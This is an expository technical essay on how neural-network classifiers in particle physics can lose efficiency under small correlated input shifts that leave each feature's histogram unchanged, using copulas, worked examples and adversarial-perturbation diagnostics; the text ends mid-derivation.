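# Why high-capacity classifiers can shift under small correlated input perturbations that leave marginal feature distributions unchanged

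## Features, joint distributions and how classifiers are validated

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes using measurements. Modern classifiers, especially deep neural networks, combine many measurements and get much of their accuracy from the relationships among them. Small coordinated changes to several measurements of the same case can therefore alter a classifier's decisions while leaving the distribution of each measurement unchanged, which makes the problem easy to miss. Most of the direct evidence comes from particle physics, where researchers train networks on simulated collisions and then apply them to real ones.

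Flek, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*, trained a network to distinguish proton collisions that produce a pair of top quarks from those that produce a pair of W bosons. At a fixed rejection rate for W pairs, the network identified 60.0% of the top-quark collisions. After small shifts to the measurements, within the errors the physicists allowed for, it identified 58.0%. Plots of the measurements before and after the shifts look almost identical, and the correlations between the measurements barely change. The loss is modest, but physicists use such plots to check their simulations, so a simulation with this kind of error could pass.

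### Events, features and scores

An event is one case to be classified, here one collision. A feature is one measured input, such as the momentum of a particle or the direction of a jet (a spray of particles produced by a quark or gluon). In the top-quark experiment, each event is a list of 12 features. The classifier computes one number, the score, from that list and compares it with a threshold. Events that score above the threshold are classified as signal, the process under study, and the rest as background. The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose score equals the threshold, here a surface that divides the 12-dimensional feature space into signal and background regions.

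A current example comes from ATLAS, one of the large experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. In *Measurement of the $|V_{cb}|$ element of the CKM matrix in $t\bar{t}$ decays* (2026), the collaboration measured a constant that governs how often a W boson decays into a charm and a bottom quark. Its network gives each event a score between 0 and 1. On simulated validation events it accepts 81% of the signal, which is its signal efficiency, and 18% of the background, so its background rejection is 82%. (Physicists also quote rejection as a factor. The same analysis identifies bottom-quark jets with a "rejection factor" of 2500 against light jets, which means that one light jet in 2500 slips through.)

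Raising the threshold increases background rejection but lowers signal efficiency, so an efficiency means little unless the rejection is fixed. Flek, Jung and colleagues fixed the rejection at 87.6%, the value they got from a cut-based rule, which is a classifier that accepts an event when a few features each pass a fixed threshold. Their rule requires more than two jets, with a transverse momentum above 60 GeV for the leading jet and above 40 GeV for the next. A second measure of quality, the AUC, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random signal event scores higher than a random background event, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

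What the score approximates explains why features matter jointly. Nachman (2019), in *A guide for deploying Deep Learning in LHC searches*, derives that a sufficiently flexible network with enough training examples approaches a score $s(x)$ for which

$$\frac{s(x)}{1-s(x)} \propto \frac{p_S(x)}{p_B(x)},$$

where $p_S(x)$ is the probability density of the whole feature list $x$ among signal events and $p_B(x)$ the same among background events. A threshold on this ratio gives the highest signal efficiency attainable at a given background rejection. If the features were independent of one another within each class, the ratio would split into a product of one-feature ratios, and histograms would contain everything the classifier needs. They rarely are independent.

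### What a histogram leaves open

The marginal distribution of a feature is its distribution taken alone, as a histogram shows it. The joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of feature values. The dependence structure is everything in the joint distribution that the marginal distributions do not fix. Take two imaginary samples of 1,000 events with two features each, both of which can only be low or high:

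| | Sample A: jet momentum low | Sample A: jet momentum high | Sample B: jet momentum low | Sample B: jet momentum high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lepton momentum low | 400 | 100 | 250 | 250 |
| Lepton momentum high | 100 | 400 | 250 | 250 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

In both samples, each feature is low in 500 events and high in 500, so the histograms agree exactly. A rule that accepts events with high lepton momentum accepts 500 from each sample. A rule that requires both momenta to be high accepts 400 from sample A and 250 from sample B. This second rule is a simple cut-based rule, so even simple rules can be sensitive to the dependence between features.

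Physicists often also look at Pearson correlations. The Pearson correlation $r$ of two features is the average product of their deviations from the mean, each divided by its standard deviation, and ranges from −1 to 1. Sample A has $r = 0.6$ and sample B has $r = 0$, so a correlation matrix, the table of $r$ for every pair of features, would show this difference.

Comparing Pearson correlations would not expose every difference, because they measure only the linear part of a relation. If one feature takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and another is its square, then $r = 0$ although the first completely determines the second. Some dependence appears only among three or more features. Suppose three features are each high half the time, and the number of high values in an event is always even. Each pair is then independent, with the same joint table as sample B, but the third feature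 is determined by the other two. Twelve features form 66 pairs, 220 triples and several thousand groups in all, and a network can in principle respond to dependence within any of them.

Physicists choose neural networks partly because these can exploit correlations between variables. In *A search for dark matter produced in association with a dark Higgs* (2025), the ATLAS collaboration notes that its network can do this, particularly where the correlations differ between signal and background. CMS, another experiment at the same collider, looked for the effect in *Measurements of Higgs boson production in the decay channel with a pair* (2022) by expanding a trained network's outputs to second order in the input features and comparing the sizes of the terms. Three mass features, and especially the correlations across them, influenced the classification most.

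### From simulation to data

Real collisions have no labels, so physicists usually train networks on simulated events, whose origin they know. They then have to show that the simulation resembles the data closely enough for a network's efficiency on simulated events to hold for real ones.

The main check is done in a control region, a part of the data with little signal, where a comparison cannot bias the analysis's result. In *Search for flavour-changing neutral-current couplings between the top quark and the Higgs* (2024), ATLAS used events with a network score below 0.5, which kept the signal share under 10%. It fitted its simulation to the data there, compared histograms of the most important input features, and found no discrepancies. According to *Shapes are not enough* (Bechtle, Flek and colleagues, 2026), analyses routinely compare marginal distributions and linear correlations but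 "rarely go beyond" these and perhaps a few two-dimensional plots. However, in the Higgs measurement above, CMS tested the two-dimensional histogram of every pair of features.

Physicists then vary the sources of error they know about. The $|V_{cb}|$ analysis has 30 separate components for the jet energy scale and 13 for the jet energy resolution. ATLAS also replaced Pythia, the program that simulates how quarks and gluons turn into jets, with another program, Herwig, and took the difference as an uncertainty. These variations change some of the dependence between features, because a wrong jet energy scale shifts several jets in an event together, but they cover only the kinds of change that someone has thought of. Nachman warns that comparing two simulation programs lumps many physical effects into a single variation, which may no longer be an adequate uncertainty when the network uses many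 features.

After estimating the uncertainties, physicists apply the network to the signal region, the part of the data where they expect the process of interest. Some first compare the network's scores on real and simulated events in a neighbouring sample. *Development of a real-time FPGA-based CNN trigger operating on full-granularity calorimeter images* (2026) describes a network to detect a rare decay of the neutral kaon, for which the researchers had only simulated signal. They ran the network on a different kaon decay that also leaves four clusters of energy in the detector, and it accepted 93.7% of the real events and 92.2% of the simulated ones. They call this "indirect support" for the simulation because the two decays differ in shape and in how their energy is distributed. The 1.5-point gap is about seven times its statistical error and not much smaller than the two points lost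 in the top-quark experiment, so a discrepancy of that size can occur in practice, whatever its cause.

The workflow assumes, as Flek, Jung and colleagues state explicitly, that the classifier will behave reliably in the full feature space if simulation and data agree in the quantities that physicists compare. This requires the simulation's dependence structure to be right, or wrong only in ways that the known variations cover. It also requires the simulation to have the same errors in the control region as in the signal region, but Bechtle and colleagues point out that different sources of discrepancy may affect the two.

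Nachman argues that a trained network, however opaque, is a fixed function of its inputs, just as jet mass is, so its output is uncertain only through those inputs. A mismeasurement that the simulation reproduces faithfully adds no uncertainty. On this view, the uncertainty depends entirely on how well the simulation models the joint distribution of the inputs. Estimating it would ideally require the full covariance matrix of the input errors, which records how the error in each feature varies with the error in every other, but Nachman calls this matrix "often not known and impractically large". It has 78 independent entries for 12 features and about 20,000 for a network that reads 200 raw measurements, and even the full matrix describes only pairwise relationships between errors.

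### Searching for the worst allowed change

Nobody can list every way in which a simulation might get the dependence structure wrong. It is possible, however, to ask how much harm the worst such error could do, and adversarial perturbations serve this purpose. A perturbation adds a small change $\delta_i$ to each feature $x_i$ of an event. An adversarial perturbation is the result of a search, among all changes that certain limits allow, for the one that most damages the classifier's decision. In physics the natural limit is the uncertainty scale $\sigma_i$, the standard deviation by which feature $i$ may plausibly be mismeasured or mismodelled. With a true class $y$ and a loss $L$ that grows as the score moves towards the wrong class, the search is

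$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(s(x+\delta),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le k\,\sigma_i \ \text{ for every } i,$$

where $k$ sets how many standard deviations are permissible. The search typically produces a coherent perturbation: small changes to several features of one event, chosen so that their effects on the score add up. This differs from the usual way of probing a network. ATLAS, for instance, ranked the inputs of its $|V_{cb}|$ network by shifting each by 1% of its standard deviation and averaging the response of the score, which says little about what happens when many inputs move together.

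The original events form the nominal sample, and the same events after perturbation form the perturbed sample. The fooling ratio is the fraction of events whose predicted class differs between the two. It also counts changes that correct a wrong prediction, so it need not equal the loss in signal efficiency.

The idea comes from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a fast way to compute such changes. The weakness persists. For a standard set of small images, the most robust model listed in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.3% of attacked ones.

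Image researchers often have a real attacker in mind, but nobody is attacking a particle detector, so physicists search for harmful perturbations purely as a diagnostic. Nachman and Shimmin (2019), in *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*, imagine a demon that sits between a collision and its measurement and confounds the network as much as it can while staying hard to notice. They add that no such demon exists, but the damage it could do sets an upper limit on the damage from an unintentional error. If that limit is low, physicists can ignore errors of the kind the demon was free to make. If it is high, the real error may still do far less damage, because nothing makes a simulation err in precisely the direction that hurts one particular network.

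The limit is also less strict than it sounds, because a search can miss the worst change. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that a network that survives every known attack on images may fail against a stronger one.

How much the result means for physics depends on which changes the search may use. Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, measure the size of a change to an event with $N$ features as

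$$\eta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\delta_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

and weigh it against the change in score that it buys. They then multiply all the uncertainty scales by a common factor and record where the decision flips. A flip at a factor of 1 or below marks a fragile decision, and one that takes a factor far above 1 marks a robust decision. These limits apply to each event separately. A histogram belongs to a whole sample, so a search that must also leave the histograms alone has to balance its changes across thousands of events: where it moves one event out of a bin, it has to move another in.

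## How a score can change when no single feature's distribution does

In a table of sample data with one row per event and one column per feature, shuffling the values within one column leaves that feature's histogram unchanged, because a histogram only counts how often each value occurs. But the shuffle changes which values occur together in an event. Ten events with two features allow 3,628,800 pairings. Puccetti and Wang (2015), in *Extremal Dependence Concepts*, describe dependence in terms of such rearrangements and note that, with enough rows, rearrangements can approximate any dependence structure.

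A classifier's score depends on the combination of values in a row, so shuffling a feature's values among rows can change it. Random shuffling makes large changes to individual values, whereas a plausible error in a physics simulation has to stay within measurement uncertainties. Three cases simple enough to calculate by hand show that small changes can also alter the scores.

### Marginal distributions and the copula

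Let $F(x_1,\dots,x_d)$ be the probability that every feature $i$ of an event is at most $x_i$, and let $F_i(x_i)$ be the corresponding probability for feature $i$ alone. Sklar's theorem states that there is always a function $C$, which statisticians call a copula, such that

$$F(x_1,\dots,x_d) = C\big(F_1(x_1),\dots,F_d(x_d)\big).$$

The functions $F_i$ are the marginal distributions and $C$ is the dependence structure. We can see $C$ in a sample by replacing each value with its rank among all values of the same feature, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The ranks of a continuous feature are evenly spread regardless of its histogram, so they retain only the information about which values of different features occur together. By the converse of the theorem, any copula combined with any set of marginal distributions gives a valid joint distribution, so a simulation that matches every histogram could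 still have any copula.

For continuous features the copula is unique. If a feature takes only whole values, as the number of jets does, several copulas fit equally well, but this doesn't affect the argument. According to Puccetti and Wang, Sklar announced the theorem in 1959 without a proof, and a complete proof for two features appeared only in 1974. *(Re-)reading Sklar (1959)* (2023) adds that the 1959 paper doesn't contain the theorem in the form that textbooks credit to it.

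The marginal distributions do limit how often two features can be high together. If one is high with probability $p_1$ and the other with probability $p_2$, both are high with a probability between $\max(p_1+p_2-1,\,0)$ and $\min(p_1,p_2)$. These are the Fréchet bounds, and *Explicit Bounds for the Distribution Function of the Sum* (Schneider, 2011) uses them to work out how far dependence can change a sum. In a sample of 1,000 events where lepton momentum and jet momentum are each high in 500, the number of events with both high can be anything from 0 to 500.

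### Two features with opposite correlations

Suppose that two features each follow a standard normal distribution in both signal and background events, but their correlation is $+r$ in signal and $-r$ in background. Neither feature can separate the classes alone, but the two together can help because they tend to have the same sign in signal events and opposite signs in background events. With equal numbers of signal and background events, the best possible rule accepts an event as signal when the product $x_1x_2$ is positive.

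A geometric argument gives its accuracy. Write $x_2 = r x_1 + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,z$ for a signal event, where $z$ is a standard normal variable independent of $x_1$. The points $(x_1, z)$ scatter evenly in all directions around the origin. The rule is wrong when $x_1$ and $x_2$ have opposite signs, and these points fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of $\arccos r$. The rule is therefore right with probability

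$$1 - \frac{\arccos r}{\pi} = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi},$$

and by symmetry the same holds for background events.

If $r$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4, accuracy falls from 66.7% to 63.1%. Both features are still standard normal in both classes, so neither feature's histogram changes. This drop takes only small changes to individual events. Recomputing $x_2$ with the lower $r$, while keeping $x_1$ and $z$ fixed for each signal event, changes $x_2$ by about $-0.1x_1 + 0.05z$, which has a root mean square of 0.11 standard deviations. If both features share the change, 0.056 standard deviations each is enough. The only decisions that change are those for events with $x_2$ close to zero, whose product was already near the threshold.

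Retraining cannot recover this loss, because the perturbation has made the two classes more alike and no classifier can exceed 63.1% accuracy at $r = 0.4$. A cruder rule, which accepts an event when $x_1+x_2$ exceeds 1, also loses accuracy because the correlation affects the spread of the sum. Its accuracy starts lower and falls less, from 56.2% to 54.7%.

### Three features that are informative only together

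Suppose three features each take the value −1 or +1. Their product is +1 with probability $q$ in signal events and −1 with probability $q$ in background events. Given the product, the four combinations that produce it are equally likely. For any $q$, each feature is then +1 half the time in both classes, and each pair of features is independent, as in the earlier three-feature example.

A parity rule, which accepts an event when the product is +1, is right with probability $q$. If $q$ falls from 0.9 to 0.8, so does the rule's accuracy, but every single-feature histogram, correlation and two-dimensional plot stays the same. In its Higgs measurement, CMS checked the two-dimensional histogram of every pair of features, and even that check could not detect such a change.

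In this version a feature has to jump from −1 to +1, which is a large change, but a continuous version needs only small ones. Each feature has a standard normal distribution, the features' sizes are independent of one another, and their signs follow the same pattern as before. The perturbation applies to every correctly classified event in which at least one feature lies within 0.05 of zero, and it reverses the sign of the feature closest to zero. No value moves by more than 0.1 standard deviations. The distributions of single features and of pairs stay exactly the same, because each affected feature was equally likely to be just above or just below zero. But about 11.5% of events have a feature that close to zero, so accuracy falls from 90% to 79.7%.

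### A plain sum of twelve features

The best rules in these two examples depend on the sign of a product, so a classifier has to combine features by multiplication or something like it to find them. A plain sum needs no such ability, yet it also responds to dependence. Take 12 standard normal features and accept an event when their sum exceeds 5. If the features are independent, the sum has a variance of 12, and 7.4% of events pass. Now let every pair of features have a correlation of 0.05. There are 66 pairs, and each adds twice its correlation to the variance, which becomes

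$$12 + 2 \times 66 \times 0.05 = 18.6.$$

The share of events above 5 rises to 12.3%, an increase of two thirds.

One way to do this is to multiply the average of the 12 values in each event by 1.24 and each value's deviation from that average by 0.975. Each feature then moves by 0.075 standard deviations (root mean square), but its histogram stays the same. A correlation matrix would show the change in a large enough sample. But with 1,000 events, each correlation has a statistical error of about 0.03, so few of the 66 entries would look unusual, although the average of all 66 would.

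The effect therefore doesn't require high capacity, meaning the ability to represent complicated functions of many inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues showed something related with logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Their model had an error rate of 1.6% when distinguishing handwritten threes from sevens. When they shifted every pixel by a quarter of its range, in whichever direction did the most damage, the error rate rose to 99%. The shifts were large and the experiment didn't keep the histograms fixed, but logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers.

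### What the marginals fix when a score adds up

The sum of 12 features is a special case of an additive score,

$$s(x) = \sum_i h_i(x_i),$$

where each $h_i$ is any function of one feature. Logistic regression has this form before its last step, which squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The best possible classifier also has this form when the features are independent within each class, because the logarithm of a product of one-feature ratios is a sum.

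The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whatever the dependence. The marginal distributions within a class therefore fix the mean of an additive score for that class. They do not fix its variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(h_i) + 2\sum_{i<j} \mathrm{Cov}(h_i, h_j),$$

because the covariances depend on how the features vary together. The pass rate, the share of events above the threshold, depends on the whole distribution of the score and so isn't fixed either. For the sum of 12 features, the mean stays at 0 while the standard deviation grows from 3.5 to 4.3. What this does to the pass rate depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0, half the events pass both before and after. At −5, the pass rate falls from 92.6% to 87.7%. More spread thus hurts a classifier twice: it pushes signal events below a threshold that lies under their mean, and background events above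 a threshold that lies over theirs.

How far could the pass rate move if dependence were completely free? Kolmogorov posed this question for the sum of two variables with known marginal distributions, and Makarov solved it in 1981. Schneider gives the answer in closed form for two normal variables with equal standard deviations. For two standard normal features and a threshold of 2, it works out as follows:

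| Dependence between the two features | Share of events with a sum above 2 |
|---|---|
| Always equal and opposite | 0% |
| Independent | 7.9% |
| Always equal | 15.9% |
| Most favourable to this threshold | 31.7% |

The pass rate is highest when the top 31.7% of each feature's values are paired in opposite order, the largest of one with the smallest of the other, so that every pair sums to at least 2. Perfect correlation gives a lower rate because it pairs the largest values with each other, which puts their sums further above 2 than they need to be. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) explains when such bounds are attainable and notes that no single joint distribution attains them at every threshold. A perturbation designed to do the most damage at one threshold will therefore not do the most damage at every other threshold.

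These bounds do not limit how far values may move. For realistic perturbations, the measurement uncertainties usually restrict the values much more than the histograms do.

If the score contains interactions, terms that depend on several features jointly, even the class mean can change. With the score $x_1x_2$, the mean is the correlation, so it moves from 0.5 to 0.4 for signal and from −0.5 to −0.4 for background. With the parity rule, the mean product for signal is $2q-1$ and falls from 0.8 to 0.6, although no correlation changes. A high-capacity network can learn interactions among many features. This improves its accuracy when the simulation models them correctly, but it also gives errors in the simulation more ways to affect the score.

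### Why coordinated moves add up

For small moves $\delta_i$, the change in the score of an event is approximately

$$s(x+\delta) - s(x) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i.$$

Each term is the slope of the score in one feature times the change in that feature. Let $a_i = \sigma_i\,\partial s/\partial x_i$ be the change in the score when feature $i$ moves by one uncertainty scale $\sigma_i$. If every feature moves by about $\sigma_i$, independently and in a random direction, the terms partly cancel and, like independent errors, add in quadrature to a typical change of $\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}$. If every feature instead moves by $\sigma_i$ in the direction that lowers the score, the terms all add up and the score falls by $\sum_i |a_i|$.

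With $d$ features, the ratio of the aligned change to the random one ranges from 1, when a single feature has all the influence, to $\sqrt{d}$, when all features have equal influence. For 12 equally influential features, random moves change the score by about 3.5 units and aligned moves change it by 12, so the ratio is about 3.5. For 200 such features, the ratio is about 14.

Goodfellow and colleagues, who first explained adversarial examples this way, expected the damage to grow in proportion to the number of inputs, $d$. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues corrected this to the square root of $d$ in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). A standard network starts training with weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$, so that its signals neither grow nor shrink from layer to layer. Random changes of a fixed size to the inputs then have about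 the same effect at any $d$, while $d$ aligned terms of size $1/\sqrt{d}$ add up to $\sqrt{d}$. They proved this for many standard architectures before training and found experimentally that the dependence on input size persists after training, though stronger regularization weakens it. Work reviewed in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows that fully connected networks with random weights already have adversarial examples at a distance of roughly the length of the input divided by $\sqrt{d}$, so the effect does not require a peculiarity of the training data.

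The same factor appears in the distance to the decision boundary. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that if the boundary is nearly flat, a move in a random direction must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the shortest move that changes the decision to have the same effect. If the move can combine only $m$ randomly chosen directions out of $d$, the factor is about $\sqrt{d/m}$. On four image networks, the average lengths agreed with this formula to within 10%, even when $m$ was a hundredth of $d$.

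That intermediate case may be the closest to a real simulation error, which comes from a few physical causes and is neither random in every feature nor chosen to do the most damage. With 12 features and three unknown causes, each pushing the features in an arbitrary direction, the worst combination would need to be about twice as large as the worst move overall to have the same effect. This is only a rough guide, because the bounds are loose for so few directions.

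Image networks have so many inputs that they can look stable under random noise. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023), Sutton, Zhou and colleagues proved that the chance of random noise crossing a nearby flat boundary shrinks exponentially with the number of inputs. They then trained networks to distinguish between pairs of classes of small photographs, where each photograph had 3,072 inputs. For a typical pair, an adversarial search fooled the network on 90% of test images. They gave each of these images 2,000 random perturbations up to five times as long as the successful adversarial one, and only 2.6% of the images ever changed class. When the random perturbations were up to ten times as long, 41% of the images changed class at least once.

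The last figure is higher than it would be if the boundaries were flat. In that case, with 2,000 attempts per image, random noise should cross the boundary for half of the images only at about 16 times the adversarial length. The boundaries may bend towards the images, or the search may have missed the shortest harmful perturbation. In either case, random noise is a poor way to look for this weakness in images. With a dozen features, the difference between random and adversarial perturbations is much smaller, since $\sqrt{12}$ is only about 3.5.

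Researchers still disagree about why high-dimensional inputs make networks fragile. In one group of theories, the cause is the geometry of the data, because almost every point lies close to a boundary if each class spreads smoothly through a high-dimensional space. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that real image classes occupy far too little of the space for these theorems to apply. The networks still became easier to fool as the resolution of the same pictures rose from 64 to 400 pixels a side. For a ResNet-50, a common type of image network, with a denoising filter, the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90% of seed photographs fell by a factor of four. The square-root law predicts a factor of 39 if nothing else changes, so resolution matters, but less than the formula implies.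 Salvatore and colleagues also attribute fragility to high dimension, but to that of the set of inputs a network assigns to one concept, and training can reduce this dimension.

### Harmful moves and random moves of the same size

Aligning features within an event helps make a perturbation effective, but the perturbation also has to push each event towards the wrong class. The example of two features with opposite correlations shows how much this matters, because changing $x_2$ alone is enough there, without aligning it with any other feature.

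Lowering $r$ from 0.5 to 0.4 changes 3.6% of decisions, all from right to wrong. Replacing those moves with random noise of the same size, 0.11 standard deviations, and rescaling $x_2$ by 0.6% to keep the width of its histogram also changes 3.6% of decisions. However, 1.8% go from right to wrong and 1.7% from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points. The fooling ratio is the same in both cases, but the loss of accuracy differs by a factor of about 30, so the ratio means little without the direction of the changes.

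A simulation error can have a consistent effect within a class even though, unlike an adversarial search, it does not use the true class of each event. Physicists simulate signal and background as separate processes, and if both simulations make two features too strongly correlated, the real data will look like the sample with the lower $r$.

### How the histograms survive

A perturbation that moves a feature in the same direction in every event visibly shifts that feature's histogram. Whether a harmful perturbation must do this depends on the slopes of the score. In an additive score with increasing functions $h_i$, raising any feature raises the score in every event. The most harmful perturbation of signal events therefore lowers every feature, which shifts all the signal histograms.

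With interactions, the slope can have different signs in different events. For the score $x_1x_2$, the slope in $x_2$ is $x_1$. Raising $x_2$ helps a signal event with positive $x_1$ and harms one with negative $x_1$. The harmful move is therefore downwards in half of the signal events and upwards in the other half, and the average of $x_2$ does not change. In general, if every event takes a harmful move of size $\sigma_i$ in feature $i$, the mean of the feature shifts by

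$$\sigma_i \times \big(\text{share of events moved up} - \text{share moved down}\big),$$

which is zero when the slopes are evenly divided.

To leave a feature's histogram unchanged, the moves must balance in each bin, not just preserve the mean. In the example, a positive $x_2$ usually comes with a positive $x_1$ in signal events, so the harmful moves mostly pull $x_2$ towards zero and would make its histogram slightly too narrow. The exact construction therefore also adds $0.05z$, which widens the distribution again. Moves that are unrelated to a feature's current value widen its histogram, but only by a second-order amount. For example, moves of 0.11 standard deviations increase the width by 0.6%.

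The additive score, a sum of 12 features, needs a different kind of balance, in which the perturbation moves all the features up in some events and down in others, depending on whether the event's average is above or below zero. Some of these moves help the classifier and others harm it, and the net damage depends on where the threshold lies. A perturbation that leaves each feature's histogram unchanged within each class can therefore shift the whole distribution of a score with interactions in the harmful direction, but it can only reshape the distribution of an additive score around a fixed mean.

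The MiniFool search of Flek and colleagues treats each event separately, so nothing in it favors balanced moves. In their later top-quark study, they criticize it for allowing one-sided shifts across the whole sample, which show up in the histograms. Their newer search adds a penalty for any difference between the histograms before and after the moves. It also penalizes the average squared move, and they describe this penalty as discouraging one-sided shifts. But upward and downward moves of the same size have the same square, so this term mainly keeps the moves small, and the balance has to come from the histogram penalty and the mixture of slopes.

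### Histograms within a class and histograms of the pooled sample

A perturbation that preserves a feature's histograms within signal and within background also preserves its histogram in the pooled sample, but the pooled histogram can stay the same while the other two change. Suppose that a feature is high in 700 of 1,000 signal events and 300 of 1,000 background events, and a perturbation changes these counts to 650 and 350. The pooled sample still has 1,000 high values out of 2,000, but a rule that accepts events with a high value now accepts 65% of the signal instead of 70%, and 35% of the background instead of 30%.

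This rule uses a single feature, so dependence between features does not contribute to the loss. The loss is not visible in the pooled histogram because signal and background events have swapped values. The result about additive scores also fails here, since the class means can change when the histograms within the classes change.

Pooling the classes can also hide a change in correlation. With equal numbers of events from two classes with correlations $+r$ and $-r$, the pooled correlation is zero for every $r$. The fall from 0.5 to 0.4 would therefore not appear in a pooled correlation matrix, but it would appear in separate matrices for signal and background.

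Several published searches hold only the pooled histograms fixed. In *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations*, Flek, Jung and colleagues (2025) built a histogram of each feature over the complete dataset, signal and background together. They then replaced an event's values with random draws from these histograms, up to 100 times, until the network's decision changed. The pooled histograms barely changed, and the correlations among the replaced features shrank towards zero. But a signal event received values typical of the whole dataset rather than of signal. If the procedure were applied to every event regardless of the network's decision, signal and background would have identical histograms, and the information in single features would be lost along with the information in their dependence. A replacement can also move a value across the feature's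 full range, so the study isolates the effect of keeping the pooled histograms but does not keep the perturbations small.

Bechtle and colleagues likewise apply their limits on histograms and linear correlations to the dataset as a whole. Their search changed the predicted class of 89% of events, on average over ten networks trained to find Higgs bosons from 30 features. Trading between classes may explain part of this high rate. In the top-quark study, by contrast, the published histogram comparison uses only top-quark events, so it checks within one class.

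In real data, physicists cannot directly compare histograms within each class, because the events have no labels and every histogram mixes signal and background. A control region with little signal allows a close approximation of this comparison for the background, but it leaves the signal histograms almost untested.

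## Why the changed decisions lie near the decision boundary

In their top-quark study, Flek and colleagues attribute the lost efficiency to events near the decision boundary that the perturbation moves into the wrong class. They say the misclassified events lie "predominantly" near the threshold and cite dedicated studies of these events, but give no fraction, distance or plot. Part of this finding can be deduced from the limits on the perturbation.

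### What the size limit already settles

Suppose that a perturbation can change the score of an event by at most $c$. An event whose score is further than $c$ from the threshold $t$ then keeps its class. If each feature may move by up to $k$ uncertainty scales, $c$ is roughly $k\sum_i|a_i|$, where $a_i$ is again the change in the score when feature $i$ moves by one uncertainty scale. To first order, an event can therefore flip only if

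$$|s(x)-t| \le k\sum_i |a_i|.$$

A small perturbation moves an event only a short distance, so any event whose classification changes must have started near the decision boundary. This is true of any classifier, including a cut-based rule.

The limit doesn't determine how many events lie that close or how steep the score is there. Where the score changes slowly, an event just above the threshold may need a longer move to fall below it than an event with a much higher score needs where the score changes steeply.

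### Net change and total flips

Let $f$ be the density of the scores within one class, and let $\Delta$ be the change in an event's score. Consider first the events whose score falls by a small amount $\delta$. They drop below the threshold if they started less than $\delta$ above it, which is true of a share $f(t)\,\delta$. Events whose score rises by $\delta$ cross in the other direction if they started less than $\delta$ below the threshold, and this is again a share $f(t)\,\delta$. Adding these shares with their signs gives the change in the pass rate, and adding them without signs gives the share of flipped decisions:

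$$\text{change in pass rate} \approx f(t)\;\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid s=t], \qquad \text{share flipped} \approx f(t)\;\mathbb{E}[\,|\Delta| \mid s=t].$$

Both averages include only events at the threshold, so small score changes elsewhere have no effect. The scale of the scores doesn't matter either, because multiplying every score by ten makes the changes ten times as large and the density a tenth as high.

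Engineers use the first formula to calculate how the probability that a system's response exceeds a threshold depends on a design parameter. According to *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient* (2025), the formula looks like the chain rule but needs a separate proof because the threshold stays fixed as the parameter changes.

Suppose the signal scores follow a standard normal distribution and the threshold accepts 60% of them. This resembles the top-quark network, which had an AUC of 0.842 and a signal efficiency of 60.0% at a background rejection of 87.6%. Two normal distributions of equal width with the same AUC would give an efficiency of 60.4% at that rejection. Accepting 60% of the signal puts the threshold at −0.253, where the density is 0.386. Efficiency then falls by two percentage points if the scores of signal events at the threshold drop by an average of $0.02/0.386 =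 0.052$, about a twentieth of the standard deviation of the scores.

The push can be even smaller if the perturbation also affects the background. To keep the background rejection fixed, physicists have to move the threshold along with the background scores. *Conditional Expectation as Quantile Derivative* treats this problem for weighted sums of random variables: a threshold that a fixed share of cases exceeds moves by the average change among the cases at the threshold. If $m_S$ and $m_B$ are the average score changes of signal and background events at the threshold, the signal efficiency therefore changes by about

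$$f_S(t)\,(m_S - m_B),$$

where $f_S$ is the density of the signal scores. Pushing signal events down by 0.026 and background events up by 0.026 costs the same two points as pushing signal events alone by 0.052.

### Random noise flips decisions too

If independent random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.052 replaces the steady push, the average absolute change is 0.041, and the second formula predicts that 1.6% of signal decisions flip. Of 100,000 signal events, about 808 drop below the threshold and 795 rise above it. The efficiency therefore falls by only 0.013 percentage points, compared with two points under the steady push, which flips 2% of decisions.

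This noise changes scores by as much as the push does. If the noise is instead matched to the push by the size of the feature changes, it flips even fewer decisions, because aligned moves can change the score by up to $\sqrt{d}$ times as much as random ones. With 12 equally influential features, random moves as large as the aligned ones would change the score by only 0.015 and flip 0.46% of decisions. With 200 such features, they would flip 0.11%. A fooling ratio of 2% could therefore be barely above the rate for noise or many times higher, so it should be reported with a random-noise baseline and a statement of how the noise was matched to the perturbation.

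Flek and colleagues report fooling ratios of 2–3% for their three tasks without such a baseline. Their two-point loss of efficiency is better evidence that the perturbation has a consistent direction, since undirected noise that flipped a similar share of decisions would have lowered efficiency by about a hundredth of a point.

For networks with thousands of inputs, the baseline can be close to zero. For an event at a distance $\epsilon$ from a flat boundary and noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius $\delta$ around it, the exponential bound of Sutton and colleagues on the chance of crossing is

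$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

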